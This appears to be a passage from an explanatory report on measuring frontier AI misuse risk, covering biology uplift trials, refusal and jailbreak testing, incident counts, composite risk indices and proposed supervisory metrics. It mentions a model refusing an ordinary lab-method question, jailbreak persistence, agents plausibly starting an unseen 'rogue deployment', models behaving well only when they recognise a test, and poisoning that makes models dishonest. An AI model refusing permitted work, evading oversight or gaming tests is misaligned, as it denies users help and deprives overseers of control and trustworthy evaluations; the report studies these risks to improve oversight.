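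| The safeguards fail | Refusal rates; resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get round the safeguards | Leading |
| The person can make use of the help | Uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model | Leading |
| The person completes the physical steps | How often suppliers of sensitive materials stop suspicious test orders | Leading |
| Harm occurs | Number and severity of incidents | Lagging |

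Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* shows why the number of steps in a plan matters. If a plan has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the plan succeeds less than 1% of the time. A model that made one step certain would only double the chance of success, to about 1.6%, but a model that raised every step to 60% would increase it to 2.8%.

Olvera's calculation assumes one attempt at each step. Someone who could try each step twice would have a 75% chance at each and about a 13% chance overall. A supervisor should therefore ask whether a model makes it easier to diagnose a failure and try again. The best-known written test in biology measures this.

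The important links differ between harms. Fraud and cyberattacks need few physical steps, so better models can quickly lead to more crime, and cases are common enough for a supervisor to count. Biological attacks need many physical steps and are very rare, so the supervisor has to rely on leading indicators. The important links also depend on the user. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, note that lone actors mainly gain information, organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and insiders can bypass the checks that stop outsiders.

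An organisation has to list the ways people might misuse its system before it can tell which links lack an indicator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most organisations do not do this systematically and describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as "immature".

### Written tests of dangerous knowledge

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. Chan and colleagues report that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores of 55% to 61% for later models.

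Such tests were most useful while models did badly on them, because companies could use a below-expert score to help rule out danger (METR, 2026). A high score removes that reassurance but does not prove that the model is dangerous. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could get this knowledge out of the models. People with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of difficult problems on a computer, some with several AI models and others with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

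Only ten people without scientific backgrounds did the written tests, and only 47 with scientific and programming experience did the longer computing tasks. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better by comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so novices were either failing to get the best available answers or rejecting them. That shortfall could shrink as people get used to AI, even if the models stay the same.

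### The randomised laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs help novices do physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off.

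The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction in the methods. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

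Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters before the results came out. The median forecasts were much higher, at 27% with AI and 12% without. The virologists among them were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%.

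The result is only weak evidence that AI gave no help. There were far fewer successes than the researchers had planned for, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the five tasks in a further analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction and more than a doubling. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

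The figures of 4.16 and 1.42 are compatible because Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers on a screen, while Hong and colleagues measured completed laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video better shows how to handle equipment and judge whether cells are healthy.

The trial may overstate the real danger because it gave participants materials and a laboratory that an attacker would have to obtain, and models without some of their usual safeguards. It may also understate the danger, since participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image of their work for the model to check. A determined attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks.

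### Why the result may not last

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and lab notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had recorded that 56 people requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the rest lacked hands-on skill.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, but only some were right. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate in the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, about twice what the original coding implied. Many of the others had failed before the hands-on part, and the models often gave wrong advice in the transcripts.

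The distinction affects how long a supervisor can rely on the trial. A better chatbot may not help novices much if they failed because they lacked practical skill, but if the cause was bad advice, the obstacle will disappear as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. But their 41% is probably too high for the whole group, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. Only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more completed experiments. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a success rate with AI of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

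Trials take too long to serve as a test for every release. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything. Between trials, companies would release models based on those tests and tighten the safeguards if a trial found a problem. This approach is reasonable only if companies can still change the safeguards after release.

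### From uplift to the chance of a disaster

An uplift figure does not measure how likely an attack is. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results.

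The forecasters also considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore raised the estimated risk only about twofold, which fits the idea that laboratory skill is one of several things needed to cause an outbreak.

These numbers are judgements, and the forecasters disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold range. The survey is more useful for showing how much a trial result should change someone's estimate than for settling the estimate itself.

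### Testing the safeguards

The simplest safeguard indicator is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so testers also need to report how often the model refuses honest requests. Answering a harmful request corresponds to a missed crisis in the financial tests, and refusing an honest one corresponds to a false alarm.

Examples of the second error are easy to find. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method used to analyse patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answer 85%. This was one question with one judge, but the refusal inconvenienced an honest user, and a dishonest one could have got the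 answer from another model.

Refusals are also a poor measure of how many people are attempting misuse. Suppose one in 1,000 biology requests is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 5% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it refuses 990 harmful ones and 49,950 honest ones, so about 98% of the refused requests are honest. A rise in refusals may only mean that more biologists are using the model.

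A high refusal rate can also give false reassurance about persistent attackers. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Better indicators are the time and skill expert testers need to get past the safeguards repeatedly, and whether the developer's monitoring detects them before they succeed. Testers should also check that the answers they obtain are correct, since bypassing a safeguard does little harm if the model's advice is wrong.

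In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. This is worrying, but the result is self-reported, and participants were answering set questions, not planning attacks. A developer might have meant to allow many of those answers. The finding is also specific to models from 2025.

### Access and open-weight release

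Developers can monitor and restrict a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can change its behaviour by training it further. Chan and colleagues describe how this happened with Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. Its developers excluded human-infecting viruses from its training data, but other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training it on such viruses. A safeguard score for an open-weight model therefore needs to include tests in which people try to remove the safeguards.

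A useful access indicator is the time between a restricted model reaching a worrying score and an open-weight model reaching the same score. If this gap has usually been nine months, a supervisor has roughly that long to strengthen other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The estimate depends on the test, because an open-weight developer may have trained its model to do well on a popular benchmark.

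Specialised AI tools, as well as general-purpose chatbots, can be misused. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the tools that the survey's researchers examined closely and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The researchers found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how freely available it was, which suggests that developers were not restricting access according to danger.

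### Detected misuse and incident counts

Developers publish threat reports about misuse they have found on their own services. Unlike laboratory tests, these reports can show what criminals are trying to do and which safeguards failed. But each company decides what to look for, how to count a case and what to publish. Counts of banned accounts can also overstate the number of criminals, because one person may open ten accounts. The reports largely miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

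Public incident databases cover more developers but have less information about each case. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses AI models to classify reports from one such collection, the AI Incident Database, by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of consistency in which two expert reviewers rated the same ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The estimate is rough because the sample was so small, but it suggests that a chart of "severe" incidents could change noticeably if someone else did the rating.

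Incident-based indicators also depend on the choice of classifier. When MIT asked eight AI models to assign incidents to the EU AI Act's risk levels, four agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. Better instructions raised the best model to the human level, but the team had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents it used to test them. It plans to check the instructions on other incidents and to reclassify the whole database, so that the effect of changing classifiers is not mistaken for a real change in incidents.

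Even perfect classification would not solve the problem of detection. The number of reported incidents depends on two things:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected

Suppose 100 incidents of misuse occur in the first year and observers detect 10% of them, so the database records 10. In the second year, 60 incidents occur and observers detect 30%, so the database records 18. Recorded incidents have risen by 80% while actual incidents have fallen by 40%. A board that looked only at the records would conclude that its policies had failed, and a company that stopped looking for misuse would appear to have improved.

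A supervisor therefore needs an estimate of the detection rate. Testers can stage misuse attempts without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 15 of 50, the detection rate is about 30%, and 18 real detections suggest 60 true incidents. With only 50 staged attempts, though, the rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, which gives 41 to 94 true incidents. Real criminals may also be harder to catch than testers.

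Another method estimates the total number of cases by comparing two separate sources. Suppose a developer finds 20 cases, the police find 15, and five appear on both lists. The developer has found a third of the police's cases. If it also found a third of all cases, there were 60. This estimate will be too low if both sources mainly find careless criminals.

Incident counts also need to be compared with the number of users. If the number of users doubles and true incidents rise by half, the average user has become less likely to cause an incident, but total harm to the public rises. A dashboard should show both incidents per user and total incidents, because the rate is a better measure of the safeguards and the total is a better measure of the harm.

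### Catastrophes that have not happened

For the most serious kinds of misuse, the incident count may stay at zero for years, which is only weak evidence about the danger. Suppose a supervisor thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.3% or 3%. Three years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely at the lower figure and 91% likely at the higher one, so the supervisor should still give the higher figure a 48% chance of being right, down from 50%. The evidence is even weaker if models became more capable during those three years, because the early years then reflect the danger from less capable models.

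Near misses provide more information than successful attacks because they are more common. They include serious attempts that failed, safeguards that testers or criminals got past, and dangerous orders that a supplier caught at the last moment. A near miss also shows which defences failed and which one worked. If several attackers got past a model's safeguards and failed only because they could not obtain materials, the supervisor knows that preventing an attack depends entirely on the suppliers. That is a reason to strengthen the safeguards even though no attack has succeeded yet.

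### What to publish

Publishing indicators lets outsiders check a developer's claims, but it can also help attackers. A ranking of models by jailbreak resistance would show a criminal which one to try first. From detailed accounts of failed attempts, a criminal could learn what to do differently.

Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess these risks before approving publication. Two of the trial's funders were represented on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies. The funders did not control the trial's design, but a board without their representatives would have been more convincing.

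When Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed the trial, they corrected an important conclusion because they could read the participants' conversations and notebooks, which the public did not need to see. Developers could adopt a similar compromise by publishing overall scores, testing procedures and error ranges, and giving the underlying records to a regulator and a few independent researchers. They could wait to disclose a specific weakness until they have fixed it or a deadline has passed. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix a weakness after release, so it has a stronger reason to finish the tests first.

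## Composite risk scores for frontier AI

A model's risk depends on both its capabilities and its safeguards, so several organisations combine scores for the two. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a less capable one with none. Some published composites rate models, others rate the companies that make them, and a proposal based on bank regulation would rate each use of a model inside a company.

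### Concordia AI's Risk Index

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covered four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts in ways that people did not intend and cannot stop. In each domain, the platform gives a model a Capability Score for what it can do and a Safety Score for how well its safeguards work and how safely it behaves in tests, then combines the two into a Risk Index.

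The choice of formula can change which model looks more dangerous. The table below applies two formulas to three invented models. The first formula averages capability with the shortfall in safety (100 minus the Safety Score). The second multiplies the two and divides by 100.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 50 | 9 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
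| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The average gives all three models the same score, even though C cannot do anything. Multiplying corrects that and ranks B as the most dangerous. This is reasonable if the Safety Score is the share of harmful requests that a model blocks, because the product then reflects how much capable help gets through. It is less reasonable when the attacker is persistent. If each attempt on A has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. For that person, A is more dangerous than B, because B's answers are easier to get but much less useful.

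Concordia AI also compares models without a formula. Its *Risk Pareto Frontier* is the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. A and B would both be on it, since A is more capable and B is less safe. C would be too, because its safety score is zero, the lowest possible. A fourth model with a capability of 60 and a safety of 40 would remove B from the frontier. In the first edition, most models on the frontier were reasoning models, which scored far higher than other models for capability and about the same for safety. The frontier needs no arbitrary weights, but it doesn't show whether A or B is riskier.

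The first edition's main finding was that the highest Risk Index any model had reached so far rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A running maximum can never fall, and a single model can raise it. During the same period, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept low scores in every domain. The indices for the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose and then declined in the cyber, biological and chemical domains, but the maximum doesn't show the decline. The maximum is still useful for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the highest-scoring one can keep using it, but it is less useful for a model that its developer has since fixed or withdrawn.

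The percentages also depend on the formula. Suppose the highest-scoring model's capability goes from 60 to 80 while its safety stays at 70. The averaged index rises from 45 to 55, or 22%, while the multiplied index rises from 18 to 24, or 33%. Readers therefore can't conclude from the figures of 50% and 17% that the danger from loss of control grew three times as much as the danger from chemical weapons.

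The choice of tests matters as much as the formula. The first edition used two tests of whether models refuse harmful biology requests. On one, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the requests, but on the other only 15% did. Concordia AI used honesty as an early-warning sign for loss of control because a dishonest model may misstate its abilities or intentions. This reasoning is sensible, but there is no record of past losses of control to show how well honesty scores predict them. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30% of all the models tested scored below 50. Top scores on some capability tests were also close to the maximum. The best score on a test of exploiting software flaws had risen from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year.

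In its headline announcing the report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that misuse safeguards were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. A single index for all four domains would have hidden that difference. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July 2026, and in August the newsletter reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This jump followed yearly rises of 17% to 50% and coincided with the new version, so it could come from the models, from changes in measurement, or from both. METR rescored older models when it added tasks to its time-horizon test, and doing the same here would separate the two.

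### Zones with an action attached

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that wrote a risk framework with Concordia AI, sorts its test results into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine release with continuous monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and one in the red zone requires suspending development, release or both. In 2025, the laboratory applied the zones to seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It placed all the recent frontier models it evaluated in the green and yellow zones.

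Unlike the Risk Index, the zones define how much danger is too much. A company can tell from a red result that it should stop, but not from learning that its model's index has risen by half. The seven areas stay separate, so a good result in chemistry cannot offset a bad one in cyberattacks. However, the zones lose detail, because a model that has just entered the yellow zone gets the same colour as one that has almost reached the red.

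In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) extend these lines to open-weight models. They define red lines as unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines as early-warning indicators. Testing a model cannot show outcomes in the world, so the claim that no model has crossed a red line is an inference from how models behaved in tests. To judge how likely and severe the harm would be, Tse and colleagues also consider where a model runs, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the damage.

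Open-weight release changes the first of these most, because the developer loses control of where and how the model runs. Tse and colleagues therefore want warning lines for open-weight models to be more cautious than those for models behind a company's own controls. Under the multiplied formula, for example, an open-weight model with a capability of 80 and a safety of 80 has an index of 16. If somebody trains away most of its safeguards and its safety falls to 10, the index rises to 72. Removing good behaviour may take only a little bad data, since later tests found that making 1% to 5% of a model's training data false was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated subjects.

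In Concordia AI's first edition, open-weight and proprietary models had similar capability and safety scores outside biology. Models with similar scores could still pose different levels of danger, because only the proprietary developers could keep their safeguards in place.

Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, produced the framework for such models. A developer knows what is technically feasible, but it also has an interest in where the thresholds are set. People without that interest should check the thresholds before a regulator adopts them.

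### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives companies letter grades for their safety practices and does not measure how dangerous their models are. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures. According to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 15 2026* (2026), Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. No company scored above C− for existential safety, the category that covers keeping control of far more capable systems.

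A company may test carefully, publish everything and earn a good grade for practice, yet still build the model most able to help an attacker, while another may have no meaningful safety policy and a model too weak to do much harm. But the grade can give earlier warning than a model score. When a company withdraws a pledge to stop development at some level of danger, its practice gets worse at once, before it has a new model to test. The 2026 edition lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that weakened or dropped such pledges.

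The institute also surveys the companies, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond in 2026. Graders who depend on disclosure cannot easily tell a company that has no safeguard from one that has a safeguard but has not described it. Marking both down gives companies a reason to disclose more, but it makes a low grade ambiguous. The institute also chooses which topics the survey emphasizes. In the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025), 16 of the survey's 34 questions were about whistleblowing policies and three were about how companies use models internally.

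Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The reviewers came from outside the institute, and its advocacy doesn't make their grades wrong. But a different panel could weigh the same evidence differently, and readers would learn more from the spread of the seven reviewers' grades than from a single letter grade.

Grades also depend on the standard graders have in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, according to the report. The 54% figure is more useful to a regulator than the median because it shows what companies could score by copying one another.

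The Fault Line's *Systemic Risk Monitor for Frontier AI Labs* measures a different risk, that a company may struggle to keep operating. Its fragility score adds points for the company's exposure in computing power, cloud services, policy, demand, societal impact, and talent and governance, then subtracts points for resilience. The points come from yes-or-no questions answered using public news. A high score indicates the kind of fragility that is closer to a bank supervisor's concerns. The score doesn't measure how much harm the company's models could do, so a highly resilient company could still be the most concerning.

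METR chose not to give a score in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that AI agents inside these companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves without any person knowing, and that they had a motive to do so. This conclusion describes a specific danger that an official can question. But it can't be charted from one quarter to the next, and readers have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see.

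### Mehta's three metrics

Mehta's July 2026 proposal tries to turn such concerns into numbers that trigger controls, as capital ratios do for banks under Basel III. It covers models that companies use internally for research, testing and production. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and most regulation applies only at release.

The first metric, *Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR), estimates how far the damage from a badly behaved model could spread:

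ECAR = C × A × R

Here *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy, and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of systems and users it could affect. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with 1 set by the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry so far. A powerful model in complete isolation would otherwise score zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for *R* above a certain level of capability.

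The second metric, *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* (CRTH), counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

Each group of testers gets two weights between 0 and 1, one for its independence from the company and one for its access to the model. Full access to the model's internals gets a weight of 1.0, and ordinary use through the company's interface gets 0.2. The third metric, the *Alignment Robustness Score* (ARS), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model refuses, follows policy and restrains its use of tools under pressure from testers.

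Mehta works through an invented case, Model X, an internal research agent with about 400 users. Its training compute is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The best estimates are 0.70 for its autonomy (range 0.55 to 0.85) and 0.15 for its reach (range 0.10 to 0.25). Its reach is higher than an isolated model's because it can write to the software pipeline that feeds the company's products. Multiplying the compute by the two best estimates gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. Mehta instead uses the top of each range, so that a company gets a higher risk score if it keeps its supervisor uncertain. This gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the illustrative boundary of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier.

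Uncertainty about reach matters more than uncertainty about autonomy in placing Model X in the strictest tier. Mehta attributes the placement to partial disclosure, citing the company's incomplete account of the agent's tools, which widens the range for autonomy. But if the company disclosed everything about the tools and the supervisor set autonomy at exactly 0.70, the result would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, which would keep Model X in that tier. If reach were settled at 0.15 and autonomy remained uncertain, the result would be 3.8 × 10²⁵, and Model X would fall below the tier.

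The tier requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing, and Model X falls well short:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X also has a robustness score of 0.62, below the required 0.75, because it refuses reliably in short tests but less reliably in long tasks under unfamiliar conditions. The company must therefore isolate the model from most of the network, block it from writing to the software pipeline until an independent audit, and freeze its tools and number of users. It must also commission an independent evaluation.

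The three metrics stay separate, and each can trigger tighter controls by itself. A company therefore cannot offset a brittle model with extra testing, just as an American bank cannot offset a weak capital ratio with another that is strong. Within each metric, however, good readings can still offset bad ones. The 0.62 figure combines good behaviour in short tests with worse behaviour in long tasks, which are closer to a research agent's usual work.

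The testing metric would be easy to satisfy. At a weight of 0.3, a company's own staff could reach 1,000 weighted hours with about 3,300 hours of work, roughly two people for a year, without any outside testing. An hour of their work counts for almost as much as an hour from the national institute (0.3 against 0.4) because the company has given the institute worse access. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and would discount testing that repeats earlier work. A separate minimum for independent hours would more directly prevent a company from satisfying the metric with internal testing alone.

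Training compute is also a doubtful basis for the first metric. GPT-5 probably used less of it than GPT-4.5 and did better on useful tasks, so if the two had equal autonomy and reach, the better model would have had the lower ECAR. To stop companies from choosing convenient values for autonomy and reach, Mehta proposes standard tables that any trained assessor would apply in the same way. Companies would publish the standard result next to their own, much as the output floor limits what banks can gain from their own risk models. Neither remedy would help if compute is a poor guide to what a model can do.

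### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta's metrics apply to one model at a time. For the industry as a whole, he proposes a *Capability Surge Index*, which measures how fast total ECAR has recently changed across the most important companies. He supplements it with two faster inputs, the dangerous-capability thresholds that models have newly crossed and the pace of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. When the index is high, a public coordinator would consider stricter controls on every major company, which it could relax when progress slows. The coordinator would have to respond to the index publicly but could depart from what it indicates. Bank supervisors have the same guided discretion over capital buffers.

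The index is flawed because it measures autonomy and reach against the industry's current leader, so the total can fall when a model improves. Suppose three companies' models each have a compute of 1 unit, an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 1, for a total of 3. If one company then builds a system twice as autonomous, that system becomes the new standard, the other two models' autonomy scores drop to 0.5, and the total falls to 2, wrongly indicating a slowdown. If the other two companies catch up, the total returns to 3, although the industry's models are now twice as autonomous as at the start. Mehta considers the moving standard appropriate for system-wide supervision, and the two faster inputs might detect the increase. A fixed reference model, like the base year of a price index, would detect it without those inputs.

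Relaxing controls when progress slows is also harder to justify for AI than for banks. A bank supervisor releases a buffer so that banks can use it to absorb losses, but a model that could help an attacker last year can still do so after its developer's progress has slowed. Mehta argues for relaxing controls partly on political grounds, because rules that loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. That may be true, but it supports loosening paperwork and testing schedules before safeguards.

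Under the proposal, the coordinator would also track what companies share, such as cloud providers, training data, software tools and starting models, to spot problems that could spread between them. It would raise a signal if the same kind of jailbreak worked at two or more companies within one reporting period. A shared weakness of this kind is the closest AI equivalent to ten banks holding the same bond, and no company could see it from its own records. The signal needs no weighting or scaling, so it would be sensible to try it first.

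Officials might ignore the index. European authorities had to publish and explain their capital buffers, but their decisions hardly followed the formula in the years studied. Mehta's coordinator would start with less authority. For that role in the United States, he suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither can currently require companies to report AI incidents, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

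### Where the banking analogy breaks down

Mehta names four differences between banks and AI companies, and each weakens a particular part of the scheme.

Auditors cannot check an AI company's capability scores the way they check a bank's balance sheet. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a false entry in one place leaves a gap somewhere else. An autonomy score of 0.70 does not have to balance against any other figure, so auditors can check whether the assessor followed the rules, but they have no second set of figures that would expose a wrong score.

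No market puts a daily price on the danger an AI company poses. Bank supervisors can watch share prices, bond yields and the cost of insurance against default, and the CISS consists almost entirely of such prices. These prices reflect a bank's risk of failure because investors lose money when it fails. Most victims of a dangerous model would never have done business with its developer, so the developer's share price mainly reflects its expected profits.

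AI capability also changes much faster than credit. In METR's recent trend, the length of tasks that AI systems can handle doubles every 129 days. At that rate, it would grow about sevenfold in the 12 months that banks may get to build up a capital buffer. Mehta therefore wants to measure over periods of weeks to a few quarters, which leaves officials less time to deliberate and less data to separate a trend from noise.

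The fourth difference is that frontier AI has no lender of last resort, so prevention has to work better than it does in banking, even though the measurements are worse.

Bank capital and hours of testing also differ as buffers. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, including causes that no supervisor had thought of. Testing helps only against the weaknesses that testers found and developers fixed, and it absorbs no losses. Mehta's controls on Model X have more in common with the restrictions that American law places on a weak bank's growth and activities. Those restrictions can reduce the damage from an unforeseen failure, but they provide no reserve to pay for it.

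### Testing a score without disasters

Back-tests on past crises give people reason to trust a financial indicator, but nobody can run such tests for catastrophic AI risk. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reports that experts found systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI harms remain limited for the vast majority of risks. Without past disasters to test against, a tester has to use easier tests, some of which a score could still fail.

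One question is whether two assessors would give the same model the same score. If one put Model X at the bottom of Mehta's ranges for autonomy and reach and another put it at the top, their ECAR figures would differ almost fourfold. Expert reviewers in MIT's small test agreed poorly on the severity of AI incidents, so agreement can't be assumed. Testers can measure agreement in a few weeks by giving the same case files to separate teams.

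Testers can also check whether a score responds to a difference they have created. They could take an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and score both versions. If the two scores barely differ, the index is not measuring safeguards. They could also score a model trained to behave well only when it recognises a test. A good Safety Score for that model would be a serious failure. Passing these checks would justify using a score to decide which models experts examine first, but not using it to forbid a release.

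Comparing one index with another takes little effort but gives weaker evidence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest value on the center's own risk index, and Concordia AI's index had also put the Claude family at the low end. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but two indices that use similar public tests will share those tests' mistakes. A ranking also cannot support the newsletter's description of the model as the "safest frontier model".

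Near misses are the best available substitute for disasters when testing a risk index. A tester could record every model's score, then wait a year and count the serious attempts at misuse that nearly succeeded. Suppose 30 of 40 near misses involve the higher-scoring half of the models, and both halves have the same number of users. That would be good evidence that the index ranks models correctly for this kind of harm, once the tester had corrected for differences in how many attempts each developer detects. But most near misses would involve fraud and hacking, and an index that predicts those well might still be useless for biological weapons, where different obstacles determine whether an attempt succeeds.

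Mehta's own plan relies on exercises in which one team plays out an attack, such as an insider stealing a model or a sudden advance at several companies together, and another responds. Observers would record how long it takes to recognise the problem, how widely companies adopt the fix, how long the attacker stays inside, and how good the disclosures are. Running some exercises with the metrics and some without would show whether the metrics help people respond faster, but not whether a model with twice the ECAR is twice as dangerous. To test that, the attackers would have to try high- and low-scoring deployments, without knowing which was which, and see where they could do more damage.

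Forecasts can cover events that have never happened. For its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks several frontier AI models every week for the probability of various catastrophes, including biological, cyber and other AI-related ones. Each model searches the web and briefly explains its probabilities. The institute says the best models are now nearly as accurate on its standard test as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The test can only score questions with known answers, so it cannot show that the models are accurate about catastrophes. The models are also the kind of system whose danger is in question, and they may have read the published risk indices that a tester wants to check.

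AIRO also asks how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. Readers can use the answers to check whether a forecaster is consistent. If a forecaster puts the risk at 2% with fast progress and 0.5% with slow progress, and thinks fast progress has a 40% chance, the overall forecast should be 1.1%. A forecaster who says 3% has made a mistake somewhere, and readers can detect it before the outcome is known. A consistent forecaster may still be wrong, as the human experts were when they overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial.

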